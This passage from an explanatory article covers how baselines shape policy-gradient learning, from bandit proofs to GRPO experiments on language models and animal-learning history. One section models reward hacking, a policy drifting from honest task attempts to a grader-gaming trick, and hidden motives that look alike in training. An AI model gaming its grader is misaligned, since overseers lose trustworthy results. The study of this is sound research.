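Raising the baseline indefinitely doesn't solve the problem either. For the two-armed problem, Chung and colleagues show that some high baselines bring the policy close to the best arm without guaranteeing that it stays there. Similarly, in their three-armed simulation, which started from equal probabilities, all 40 runs with the high baseline identified the best arm, but their rewards varied more than with the minimum-variance baseline.

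The lock-in also depends on the policy choosing its own training data. If a separate sampling rule gives every arm a high enough probability, and the algorithm corrects for the difference between that rule and the policy, the natural policy gradient converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline. The rule keeps sampling the best arm even when the policy has made it unlikely. The minimum probability can shrink over time, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps.

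### Why pushing down a rewarded action helps

A gap baseline requires knowledge that the learner doesn't have. The policy's mean reward is closer to what practitioners use. In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei and colleagues (2023) studied this baseline with the same sampled natural gradient and any number of actions. Without a baseline, the policy may settle permanently on worse actions if all rewards are positive. They proved that subtracting the current policy's true mean reward makes the policy converge to the best action with probability 1. The expected shortfall from the best reward then shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t, the number of steps.

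Variance can't explain the difference, because it is unbounded with or without the baseline. The average squared size of the update includes a term for each action, which is r(a)²/π(a) without the baseline and (r(a) − R̄)²/π(a) with it. Both terms can grow without limit as the action becomes rare.

The baseline changes how quickly a lucky action takes over. Without one, each draw of an action with a positive reward adds at least a fixed amount to its logit. If the policy keeps drawing that action, the total probability of the other actions falls exponentially, and the lock-in from the two-armed problem can occur. With the mean reward as the baseline, the coefficient shrinks as the action takes over, because the mean approaches that action's reward. Mei and colleagues show that the total probability of the other actions then falls no faster than about 1/t.

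That is just slow enough for the policy to eventually draw another action. Suppose the chance of drawing one at step t is exactly 1/t. The chance of never drawing one from step 2 to step T is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (T − 1)/T, which equals 1/T and goes to zero as T grows.

This example again uses arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.1. The mean reward is 0.696, so the arm worth 0.7 has an advantage of only +0.004, and a draw adds 0.0004 to its logit. Its probability therefore barely rises before the best arm is drawn. When that happens, the best arm's logit rises by about 3, and its probability jumps from 1% to 17%. The mean reward is then 0.746, so the next draw of the arm worth 0.7 has a coefficient of about −0.046 and lowers that arm's logit.

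Without a baseline, each draw of that middle arm would add about 0.07 to its logit and lower the best arm's probability by roughly 7%. The chance of never drawing the best arm again would be about 86%.

Subtracting the baseline therefore limits how much probability an inferior action can gain from its own reward, and it turns that gain into a loss once better actions raise the policy's expected reward above that action's. Mei and colleagues proved that in noise-free problems, no sampled update with this baseline lowers the policy's expected reward. The sampled action gains probability if its reward is above the expected reward and loses probability if it is below, while the other actions keep their relative proportions.

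They tested the result in a harder simulation with 20 actions. The best action had a mean reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95, but each draw of the best action gave a reward of either −2.03 or 3.97. The policy began with about 88% of its probability on the second-best action. It moved away from that action, as the theorem predicts, but only after about 8 million updates.

The theorem also assumes a baseline equal to the policy's true mean reward, and for noisy rewards the learning rate in the proof depends on the true averages too. These values are unknown in a real training run. Mei and colleagues leave open the effect of using an estimated baseline.

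### The ordinary policy gradient

The permanent lock-in does not occur with the ordinary policy gradient. For the two-armed problem, Chung and colleagues proved that the probability of ending up close to the best policy approaches 1 for any baseline.

The reason is the factor 1 − π(a) in the ordinary softmax update, which shrinks the steps as an action's probability approaches 1. With two arms and no baseline, drawing the same rewarded arm repeatedly reduces the other arm's probability only about as fast as 1/t. So even without a baseline, the ordinary gradient has the damping that the natural gradient gets from the value baseline.

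Baudry, Johnson and colleagues describe a more general result, that a softmax policy trained with stochastic gradients converges to the best action at any constant learning rate. Their own work concerns regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. For problems with two actions, they found a learning-rate threshold below which regret grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The threshold applies to every problem with a given gap in expected reward between the actions, and it falls as the gap shrinks. Training runs that eventually converge to the best action can therefore still differ greatly in regret.

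The damping that prevents lock-in also slows escape. In the previous example, the best arm had a probability of 1%, and drawing it once under the natural gradient raised that to 17%. Under the ordinary gradient, with the same baseline and learning rate, the same draw would raise it to only 1.06%. Chung and colleagues saw such delays when they simulated the ordinary gradient. Starting from equal probabilities, some of the 40 runs with the low baseline hadn't reached the best arm by the end of training, while every run with the other baselines had.

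The gap baseline also no longer guarantees that every draw makes progress. Suppose the policy picks arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 with probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5%, and the baseline is 0.85. If it draws the worst arm, the ordinary update lowers that arm's logit but raises the middle arm's logit 18 times as much as the best arm's. With a learning rate of 0.1, the best arm's probability falls from 5.0% to 4.7%.

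Results are less consistent in problems with several steps. Chung and colleagues used a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room. With ordinary policy gradients, low fixed baselines made the agent settle early on a nearby goal. The best fixed baseline was 0.5, which is below the discounted return of the best goal (about 0.87) and above those of most other goals.

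They then returned to pairs of baselines with equal variance in the same rooms. With the natural gradient, low baselines again left agents stuck, in one case with a policy that reached no goal. With the ordinary gradient, the choice of baseline within a pair made little difference at first. When they scaled the changes to match the size of the updates, the higher baselines kept the agent exploring more but lowered its returns. They write that they don't fully understand why the two gradients behave so differently here.

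### "Wedding" and "party"

So far, the baseline has kept the policy from settling on an inferior action. But it may also drive the policy towards a single answer when another is nearly as good. Suppose a model can complete the phrase "We had a" with "wedding", which earns 1, or "party", which earns 0.5, and both words start out equally likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, each update adds the advantage directly to the logit of the chosen word, then sets the value estimate to the latest reward.

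| Word chosen | Value estimate before | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 0 | +1 | 0.73 |
| party | 1 | −0.5 | 0.82 |
| party | 0.5 | 0 | 0.82 |
| wedding | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.88 |

On the second draw, "party" earns 0.5 and gets an advantage of −0.5. On the third it earns 0.5 again, but the logits stay the same because the value estimate has changed since the second draw. Each later switch to "party" gives that word another advantage of −0.5, and each switch back gives "wedding" another 0.5. The gap between the logits keeps growing, and the probability of "wedding" approaches 1, a loss of variety that researchers call mode collapse.

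The jumping value estimate makes the process easy to see but doesn't cause it. With an exact value estimate, "wedding" would still have a positive advantage as long as "party" had any probability. Plain REINFORCE has the same expected update, so it would also keep widening the gap. The underlying cause is that maximising expected reward means giving the single highest-reward answer a probability of 1, which finite logits can't reach.

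The standard update is correct if the designer wants the rewards to measure something to be maximised, because "wedding" should then win. It is wrong if the designer uses a reward of 0.5 to mean that "party" is an acceptable answer that deserves a modest boost.

A proposed alternative for designers who take the second view is action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), which replaces the value estimate for the situation with a separate prediction for each action. If the predictions start at 0, "wedding" gets an advantage of 1 on its first draw and "party" gets 0.5. If each prediction then jumps to the observed reward, all later advantages are zero. The logits have risen by 1 and 0.5, in proportion to the rewards, and training stops at probabilities of 62% and 38%.

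This baseline depends on the action just drawn, so the expected update is no longer the gradient of expected reward, and the policy doesn't converge to the best action. That is intentional, but the amount of reinforcement depends heavily on how fast the predictions approach the rewards. If each draw closes a tenth of the gap between an action's predicted and actual reward, the action's advantages add up to ten times its reward. The logits then rise by 10 and 5, and "wedding" ends up with a probability above 99%.

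ACTDE's designers tested it on a small three-layer transformer that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The model could only output "cooperate" or "defect", and alternating between them earned the most reward. PPO learned to alternate almost immediately and did so with a probability close to 1. ACTDE also learned to alternate at first, with an average probability above 0.9 over ten trials, but this had drifted down to about 0.7 by 10,000 training passes.

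ACTDE avoided collapse onto one strategy, as predicted. But individual trials differed, and the probabilities didn't clearly settle at the values the theory gives. They may have been drifting towards an equal split, which would mean the policy was slowly losing what it had learned. The results also changed with details such as whether the program normalised the advantages.

The main proponent of ACTDE had expected it to help with language models because he thought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) caused their mode collapse. Later evidence persuaded him that RLHF contributes less to it than he had believed, though he still considers the analysis correct under its assumptions.

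### Equal rewards and unequal starts

A policy can also concentrate on one action when another earns exactly the same reward. The research group Geodesic published toy models of this in 2026. In the simplest, a softmax policy has three actions, two of which share the highest reward. Under the exact expected update, whichever of the two starts out more likely eventually dominates.

The expected logit change, η π(a)(R(a) − R̄), shows why. Suppose actions X, Y and Z earn 1, 1 and 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The mean reward is 0.6, so X and Y both have an advantage of +0.4. But before scaling by the learning rate, X's logit rises by 0.16 and Y's by only 0.08, because the policy chooses X twice as often. X is then more than twice as likely as Y, and the next expected update increases that ratio again.

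Geodesic's proof covers training in infinitely small steps. The logit of X minus the logit of Y changes at a rate proportional to (π(X) − π(Y)) times their shared advantage. That advantage stays positive as long as Z has any probability, so if X or Y is ahead, its lead can only increase.

No permitted baseline can remove this effect, because it comes from the expected update. The exact natural gradient would remove it, because it raises both logits equally, which keeps the ratio between X and Y at 2 to 1.

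With sampled updates, chance can create the initial lead. Geodesic started policies with X and Y equally likely and trained them with RLOO. Different runs ended with very different mixtures of the two, depending on the samples they drew early in training. Larger groups and smaller learning rates reduced the variation between runs.

The group also modelled a case with unequal rewards. An AI can attempt tasks honestly and succeed 80% of the time, or use a trick that always gets full marks without doing the task. Honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.8, the trick earns 1, and a third action earns nothing. When the honest strategy and the trick started out equally likely, the exact update led the policy to the trick. If the trick was rare enough at the start, the policy learned the honest strategy first, but switched to the trick with enough further training.

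Some numbers show when the switch happens:

| Probabilities (honest, trick, failure) | Mean reward | Expected logit change, honest | Expected logit change, trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.02, 0.08 | 0.74 | +0.054 | +0.005 |
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.796 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0 | 0.81 | −0.010 | +0.010 |

Early on, the honest strategy gains ten times as much as cheating because the policy uses it much more often. By the second row, the two gains are about equal. In the last row, the mean reward has passed 0.8, so training now makes the honest strategy less likely even though its average reward hasn't changed. Subtracting the baseline helped the policy move away from the arm worth 0.7, but here it leads the policy to cheat because the grader scores cheating higher.

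With small groups and large steps, a few early draws of the trick were enough for some runs to learn it, even from starting points where the exact update would have learned the honest strategy within the same number of steps.

Geodesic applied the same mathematics to motives. Suppose two internal patterns of reasoning produce the same actions in training but different ones elsewhere. The grader rewards them equally, so the pattern that is more common at the start takes over. The success rate during training is the same whichever pattern that is. This assumes that training adjusts each pattern's share as if the pattern had its own logit. A real model need not have such logits, and may not behave as if it did.

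### From a few actions to a large network

The two-armed and three-armed bandits prove that lower variance does not always mean better learning, and that a baseline can affect more than the noise. A single counterexample can refute a general claim, even if it comes from a small problem. But the bandit examples don't establish how often this matters in a network with billions of parameters.

The convergence guarantees are harder to transfer to language models because they depend on the policy eventually drawing every action many times. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 500 tokens, and training will only ever draw a tiny fraction of them. Even with 20 actions, the policy in the simulation by Mei and colleagues needed millions of updates to move away from the second-best one. For a language model, what the policy learns in a limited number of updates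 matters more than where it would end up after infinitely many.

Most of these proofs also give each action its own logit. In a network, responses share parameters, so lowering the probability of one rewarded response can also lower the probability of similar but better responses, or raise the probability of unrelated ones. This could weaken the benefit that the value baseline has in a bandit, where the probability taken from an inferior action goes to its competitors in known proportions. Sharing parameters could also help, if the policy learns from one bad response to avoid others like it.

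Baselines may have weaker effects in language models than in the most dramatic simulations. Chung and colleagues found the largest differences when the policy initially gave bad actions a high probability, and smaller ones at low learning rates. Developers usually start from a pretrained model that already has some skill at the task, update it in small steps, and average over many responses. But a pretrained model is also much more likely to give some equally good answers than others, and under that condition Geodesic's toy policies narrow down to one answer. Geodesic says its toy models don't prove that this happens in language models. It proposes training language models that have a harmless habit unrelated to their reward, then measuring whether the habit spreads.

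## Training experiments with language models

Researchers have trained language models with different baselines, or without any of the updates that raise an answer's probability, or without any of those that lower it. They then measured the models' accuracy or the probabilities of their answers. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems and models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

### Raising and lowering the baseline

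Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged only if the samples come from the policy being trained. Generating and grading answers is slow, so developers often train on samples from an older copy of the policy, which is called off-policy training. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies the baseline's effect in this setting. Its algorithm draws answers from a sampling policy μ and updates the current policy π, weighting each answer by r − V, its reward minus an adjustable baseline, without correcting for the difference between the two policies.

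For a softmax policy with one logit per answer, the average change in the logit of answer k, before multiplying by the learning rate, is

μ(k)(r(k) − V) − π(k)(V^μ − V),

where V^μ is the mean reward of the sampling policy. The first term stays constant until new samples arrive. If V is below V^μ, the second term acts as a brake that gets stronger as the answer becomes more likely, so the probabilities settle and several answers can survive. At V = V^μ the brake disappears. Each logit then keeps changing at a constant rate, and the answer with the largest μ(k)(r(k) − V) takes all the probability. Above V^μ, the second term speeds up the growth of answers that are already likely.

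The answer that takes over need not be the best one. Suppose the older copy gives A, B and C (still worth 1, 0.5 and 0) with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so that its mean reward is 0.3. If training continues on these samples until the probabilities settle, the formula gives the following results:

| Baseline | Final probabilities of A, B and C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.67 |
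| 0.2 | 0.30, 0.70, 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 |

With a baseline of 0.3, A has a coefficient of 0.7 and B has 0.2, but B appears four times as often, so its logit rises by 0.08 per step and A's by 0.07. The policy eventually always chooses B, and if it then generates the next round of samples, A never appears again. With a baseline of 0, A still has some probability after the first round, is as likely as B after the second, and is twice as likely after the third.

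Arnal and colleagues proved that training with any baseline below the sampling policy's mean reward produces a policy at least as good as the sampling policy. At or above the mean, this guarantee no longer holds, and the policy typically keeps only one answer. In a simulation with 100 actions and a mean reward of about 0.54, the number of actions the policy kept fell to one as soon as the baseline reached that mean.

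They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with eight answers per question, a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They replaced the copy of the model that generated the answers every 250 steps. The baseline was the group's mean reward plus a fixed shift, which they varied from −0.5 to +0.3. With negative shifts, training accuracy tended to improve as the shift approached zero, and test accuracy showed the same trend more weakly. With a shift of zero or more, accuracy collapsed, and larger shifts made this happen sooner. In a separate comparison, all seven runs with a shift of 0 collapsed, while runs with a shift of −0.1 were more stable. Experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct supported the same conclusion.

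A shift of −0.1 is small compared with the gap of 2 between the two rewards. In a group where four of the eight answers are correct, it changes the coefficients from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −0.9. In groups where all the rewards are equal, it changes the coefficients from zero to positive. If all eight answers are wrong, each gets a coefficient of +0.1, so the update reinforces answers with a reward of −1. With a shift of +0.1, eight correct answers would each get a coefficient of −0.1.

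A high baseline destroyed diversity here, although it kept the policy exploring in Chung and colleagues' on-policy bandit experiments. The results differ because of where the samples come from. In on-policy training, an answer soon stops appearing once updates lower its probability. Here, an old copy of the policy keeps producing that answer, so training continues to lower its probability long after the current policy has stopped choosing it.

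Arnal and colleagues left out the usual correction for off-policy samples, along with clipping and KL penalties, so standard PPO or GRPO may have a different threshold. They suggest a shift of about −0.1 as a possible safeguard, but say larger experiments are needed.

### Training only on failures

If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the algorithm learns only from correct answers when the baseline is 0 and only from wrong ones when it is 1, because each answer's coefficient is its reward minus the baseline. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight answers per problem. One version used only correct answers and raised their probability, and the other used only wrong answers and lowered theirs.

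They measured the share of problems that the model solved at least once in k attempts. The table gives the results for 1 and 256 attempts:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
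| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |

Training on wrong answers alone raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, although it never directly increased the probability of a correct answer. It also preserved the untrained model's success rate over 256 attempts, while training on correct answers alone lowered that rate by 5.7 points. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are less informative because the test has only 30 problems.

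Zhu and colleagues explain the result by how the softmax update redistributes probability. When the update lowers the probability of a wrong token, the alternatives that were already likely gain the most. Raising the probability of a correct token takes probability away from tokens that lead to different correct solutions. Training on correct answers alone therefore made the outputs much less varied, while training on wrong answers alone kept almost all of the original variety.

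Baselines of 0 and 1 give the same expected update in strictly on-policy training, so the expected update alone can't explain this difference. The individual sampled updates do differ, as in the bandits where equally noisy baselines led to different outcomes. The training also wasn't strictly on-policy, because Zhu and colleagues split each batch of 1,024 questions into smaller batches for several updates.

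The second model was Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length in a "thinking" mode but was trained with that mode switched off. Training on wrong answers alone brought its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO and 94.5% for the untrained model in thinking mode. Training on correct answers alone brought no improvement. In this case the model already had the ability, and making wrong answers less likely was enough to bring it out.

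A compromise method trained on both correct and incorrect answers but gave the correct ones a tenth of the weight. It matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH on a single attempt and reached 96.7% with 256 attempts. Zhu and colleagues recommend it for models that already have strong abilities, such as the Qwen models they tested. If a model rarely gives a good answer, lowering the probability of its bad answers shifts little probability to good ones.

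Training only on failures doesn't show what downward pushes do when upward ones are also present. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang and colleagues found that the downward pushes in PPO worked against the upward ones. GRPO training of Gemma4-E4B to call software functions showed much the same pattern. They tested negative-only training on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using a method for making a model forget chosen information. In that test, by contrast, the downward pushes consistently moved the model towards the answers it gave at the end of training.

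The success of training on failures alone is therefore no evidence that downward pushes play the same role in ordinary GRPO. The final answers also may not be the best available, so moving away from them could help or hurt.

Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the downward pushes during training. One schedule strengthens them as the share of groups with only successful answers rises. Their adjusted versions of PPO and GRPO scored higher than the standard ones across the models and tasks they tested.

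### Correct answers that become less likely

When a GRPO group contains both correct and wrong answers, each correct answer has a positive advantage, but that doesn't guarantee that the update makes it more likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept only the questions with both correct and wrong answers. For each one, they made a single GRPO update from the same starting parameters and recorded the average change in the log-probability of that question's correct answers.

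Deng and colleagues did this with three models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on MATH or AIME questions. In all three, many correct answers gained very little probability, and some lost probability, including those for a significant portion of the questions given to the DeepSeek model. They call this effect "lazy likelihood displacement". When they set all negative advantages to zero and repeated the updates, the correct answers that had gained least usually gained much more, so the negative advantages on wrong answers were largely responsible.

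The effect comes from parameters that different answers share. A language model's last layer computes every token's logit from a list of numbers called the hidden state, which represents the text so far. When an update with coefficient c acts on a token in a wrong answer, its effect through this layer on the log-probability of a token in a correct answer is approximately

η · c · (similarity of the errors) · (similarity of the hidden states).

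The error of a sampled token is the list of values 1[v = token] − π(v) for every token v in the vocabulary. The similarity of two lists is their dot product.

Suppose the model is choosing between two words, each with a probability of 0.5, and the hidden states are identical, so their similarity is 1. The wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If both answers used the first word, both errors are (0.5, −0.5), their similarity is 0.5, and the update lowers the log-probability of the correct answer's word by 0.5η. If the answers used different words, the errors are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), their similarity is −0.5, and the update raises that log-probability by 0.5η. Penalizing a wrong answer therefore makes a correct one less likely where the two use the same words and more likely where they differ.

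Many wrong answers are nearly identical to correct ones. In one example, the question was how many primes below 30 are odd. The wrong answer set up the problem correctly but left 29 out of its final list, giving a count of eight instead of nine. GRPO gives every token in that answer the same negative advantage, including those in the correct steps. Other wrong answers contained the right number in the wrong format.

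A step that appears in both correct and wrong answers may become less likely even though the correct answers have a positive advantage. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, so the advantages are +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the same step appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones. The step's total coefficient is 1 − 3 = −2, so the update makes it less likely. If the correct answer loses more probability on such steps than it gains elsewhere, the whole answer becomes less likely, despite its reward of 1 and advantage of +1.

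Deng and colleagues used the similarities to predict which questions would show the effect. They ranked 47 questions for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and compared the ten with the highest predictions to the ten with the smallest measured gains. Six questions appeared in both lists, compared with about two expected by chance. For the DeepSeek model, with 57 questions, five appeared in both. The theory therefore identifies some of the affected questions but misses many others.

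They also tested a correction that removes or reduces the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that interfere most with correct answers. In the single-update test, removing these penalties raised the probability of correct answers more than GRPO did on every question shown. Removing the penalties on an equal number of randomly chosen tokens helped much less.

Full training runs gave smaller improvements. Over five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.9% with the correction and 41.1% with ordinary GRPO. It averaged 39.8% without negative advantages, so lowering the probability of wrong answers helped overall. Qwen2.5-3B's average rose from 33.9% to 36.3%, but that gain came entirely from one test, where its score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. Its combined score on the other four fell slightly.

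*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theorem to models that call tools, such as a search engine, while they answer. It predicts more interference when wrong answers resemble correct ones and when the model assigned the wrong answers low probability. The second prediction follows from the definition of the error, since 1 − π is close to 1 for a low-probability token.

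### Failures that beat their group

GRPO can also give a positive advantage to an answer with a negative reward, if the rest of its group did worse. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *CoRPO*, where they trained Qwen3-8B as a verifier. The verifier reads two solutions to a problem, one correct and one wrong, and rates each on a scale of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Its reward is 1 if it rates the correct solution at least 3 points higher, and 0.5 if it rates it 1 or 2 points higher. The reward is −1 if it rates the two equally or the wrong solution up to 2 points higher, and −2 if it rates the wrong solution more than 2 points higher.

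Suppose four failed attempts receive rewards of −1, −2, −2 and −2. The group mean is −1.75, so GRPO gives the first attempt an advantage of +0.75 before dividing by the standard deviation. The update makes that attempt more likely, even though it failed. In a representative batch from early in a GRPO run, 18% of all attempts were failures with positive advantages.

CoRPO replaces the baseline with the larger of the group mean and a fixed threshold for a correct answer, here 0. In the example, the baseline becomes 0 and the advantages are −1, −2, −2 and −2. The worst failures still get the most negative advantages, but no failure can get a positive one. Once the group mean is above 0, CoRPO works like GRPO and compares successful attempts with one another. The share of attempts that used the group mean as their baseline rose from about 30% early in training to 80%.

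Garg and colleagues trained separate verifiers on coding and mathematics, and tested each on both. The table shows the average accuracy over 16 attempts:

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse than GRPO on the subject used for training and slightly better on the other one. Garg and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation, which they attribute to GRPO reinforcing habits that work only on the training subject. The evidence is modest, because the gain on coding after training on mathematics is only 0.2 points, and the 1.5-point gain on mathematics after training on coding is about the same size as the losses on the training subjects.

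Giving the best of several failures a positive advantage could help the policy improve if an attempt with a reward of −1 is closer to success than one with a reward of −2. In the three-answer example, training reinforced B early on and suppressed it later. For this verifier, however, the less severe failures include giving both solutions the same rating, and reinforcing those failures could teach the model to avoid choosing between them.

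### Correct answers by luck

When rewards are simply right or wrong, GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.87. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the lone success may be a guess. A model that guesses on a question with four options averages four correct answers out of 16 but gets exactly one about 5% of the time. GRPO then reinforces that guess as strongly as it would a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

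They use the term "spurious advantage" for the part of the push that comes from guessing. It can also occur in problems without listed options. About 56% of the MATH training problems have types of answers with relatively few possible values, such as small whole numbers and simple fractions. A model that answered "2" to every problem would get 2.69% of them right.

Their replacement, SignBalance, gives every correct answer the same advantage, however rare it is, and scales the advantages of the wrong answers so that the upward and downward pushes balance. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH with 16 answers per question and tested it on eight sets of mathematics questions. SignBalance averaged 36.6%, compared with 34.2% for GRPO and 36.3% for DAPO, the variant that discards groups whose answers all get the same reward. On AQuA, a multiple-choice test, SignBalance scored 35.4% and GRPO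 scored 29.5%, which was below the model's 31.9% before this training. On MATH-500, where answers are free-form, SignBalance scored 53.6% and GRPO scored 56.6%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 43.8% and GRPO averaged 42.8%.

Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO misleads the policy towards guessing. A lucky guess can get a large positive advantage in one group, but guessing is not necessarily reinforced on average. The advantages in a group add up to zero, and with right-or-wrong rewards an answer's expected advantage rises linearly with its chance of being correct, so it is zero when that chance equals the policy's average success rate on the question. If guessing works 25% of the time and the policy succeeds 40% of the time overall, guesses have a negative advantage on average, even after GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

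Training reinforces guessing on average only if guessing works better than the policy's other ways of answering, which might happen early in training with a very weak model. Otherwise, large updates toward lucky guesses mostly add noise, although noise can matter when groups are small and training is short. Wang and colleagues haven't yet measured how SignBalance changes the model's reasoning, so the higher scores with SignBalance don't establish that the model guesses less.

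### Rewards assigned at random

Even when a model guesses, its reward still depends on whether the answer is correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) removed this dependence by assigning rewards at random. GRPO training with these random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for training with rewards for correct answers.

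Training with spurious rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write Python code more often as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. The share of answers with code rose from about 65% before training to more than 90% after. Answers with code were more often correct, so accuracy rose as they became more common, even though the rewards did not favour answers with code.

Without clipping, random rewards have no average effect. Every answer is equally likely to end up above or below the mean of its group, so its expected advantage is zero and the pushes cancel over many samples. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping upsets this balance when training takes several steps on each batch. With the common limits of 20% in each direction, clipping affects rare and common tokens differently:

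| Probability at sampling | Upward pushes stop above | Downward pushes stop below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| 0.90 | 1.08, which is impossible | 0.72 |

If updates on other tokens raise the rare token's probability above 0.024, clipping leaves only downward pushes, which bring it back. If they lower it below 0.016, clipping leaves only upward pushes. For the common token, only the second case can occur, so clipping can cause a net push up but never a net push down. Common tokens therefore tend to gain probability over rare ones, whatever the rewards measure. In Qwen2.5-Math, this would favour the habit of writing code. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, or set up training so that it never occurred, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model.

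The results also depended strongly on the model. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models generally didn't improve with random rewards. This fits the explanation, because making a model's existing behaviors more common helps only if those behaviors lead to correct answers.

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, raised the further possibility that Qwen had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly more than half the time, but it almost never did so with questions published after its release. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have memorised, and only accurate rewards consistently improved performance on them. Some of the gain from random rewards may therefore have come from the model recalling answers more reliably.

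In *Exploration v.s. Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether clipping alone could explain the improvement. They found that clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that greater predictability doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They also argued that random rewards can help in settings without contamination. The cause of the higher accuracy remains disputed, but the increase in code shows that a behaviour can become more common during training even when the rewards carry no information about it.

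### Where reward and reinforcement separate

Of these experiments, the single-update test by Deng and colleagues gave the most direct evidence of reinforcement, because only they measured how the probability changed for the same answers that had received the rewards.

| Finding | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward without reinforcement | In the negative-only training of Zhu and colleagues, correct answers earned a reward but got no upward push of their own | The training rule sets their coefficient to zero; their total probability still rose because wrong answers lost probability |
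| Reinforcement without an informative reward | Qwen2.5-Math wrote code more often after training with random rewards | The behaviour's frequency before and after training |
| A positive advantage without a rise in probability | In the experiments of Deng and colleagues, some correct answers became less likely | Log-probabilities before and after one update |

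## Experiments on reward and learning in animals

The term "reinforcement" comes from research on animal learning, where psychologists already had to distinguish it from "reward". The same food can strengthen a response in one experiment and weaken it in another, depending partly on what the animal has learned to expect.

### The law of effect

A cat shut in a box that opens only with a latch scratches and pushes at many things before it gets out, but over repeated trials it gets out sooner and sooner. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, explained such learning with a "law of effect". Under this law, when an animal makes several responses in the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more likely to recur there, and those closely followed by discomfort become less likely. Greater satisfaction strengthens a response more. Thorndike defined a satisfying state of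 affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep.

The timing of a reward also matters. Thorndike expected a cat to learn quickly to turn a button that opened its box after 1 second, but almost certainly never to learn if the box opened after 500 seconds.

Under Thorndike's law of effect, a satisfying effect stamps in a connection between situation and response. Hearst points out that the animal, on this account, does not come to expect anything. In this respect the law resembles plain REINFORCE, which has no baseline.

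The word "reinforcement" came from Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs learned to salivate at a sound that came before food. According to the review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, he used it to mean the strengthening of the association between the sound and the food. *The etymology of basic concepts in the experimental analysis of behavior* (Dinsmoor, 2004) traces many of the field's terms to Pavlov but finds that their meanings often changed substantially. B. F. Skinner, for example, applied "reinforcement" to consequences of an animal's own behaviour. Skinner's animals had to respond before they got food, whereas Pavlov's dogs got it after the sound whatever they did.

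Skinner (1953), in *Operant Behavior*, defined a reinforcer purely by its effect. To test whether an event is a reinforcer, an experimenter counts how often a response occurs, makes the event follow it, and counts again. For example, Skinner opened a food tray whenever a hungry pigeon raised its head above a line that it rarely reached. Within a minute or two the bird's head seldom dropped below the line, so food was a reinforcer for that pigeon under those conditions. Removing something unpleasant, such as a loud noise, can also be reinforcing.

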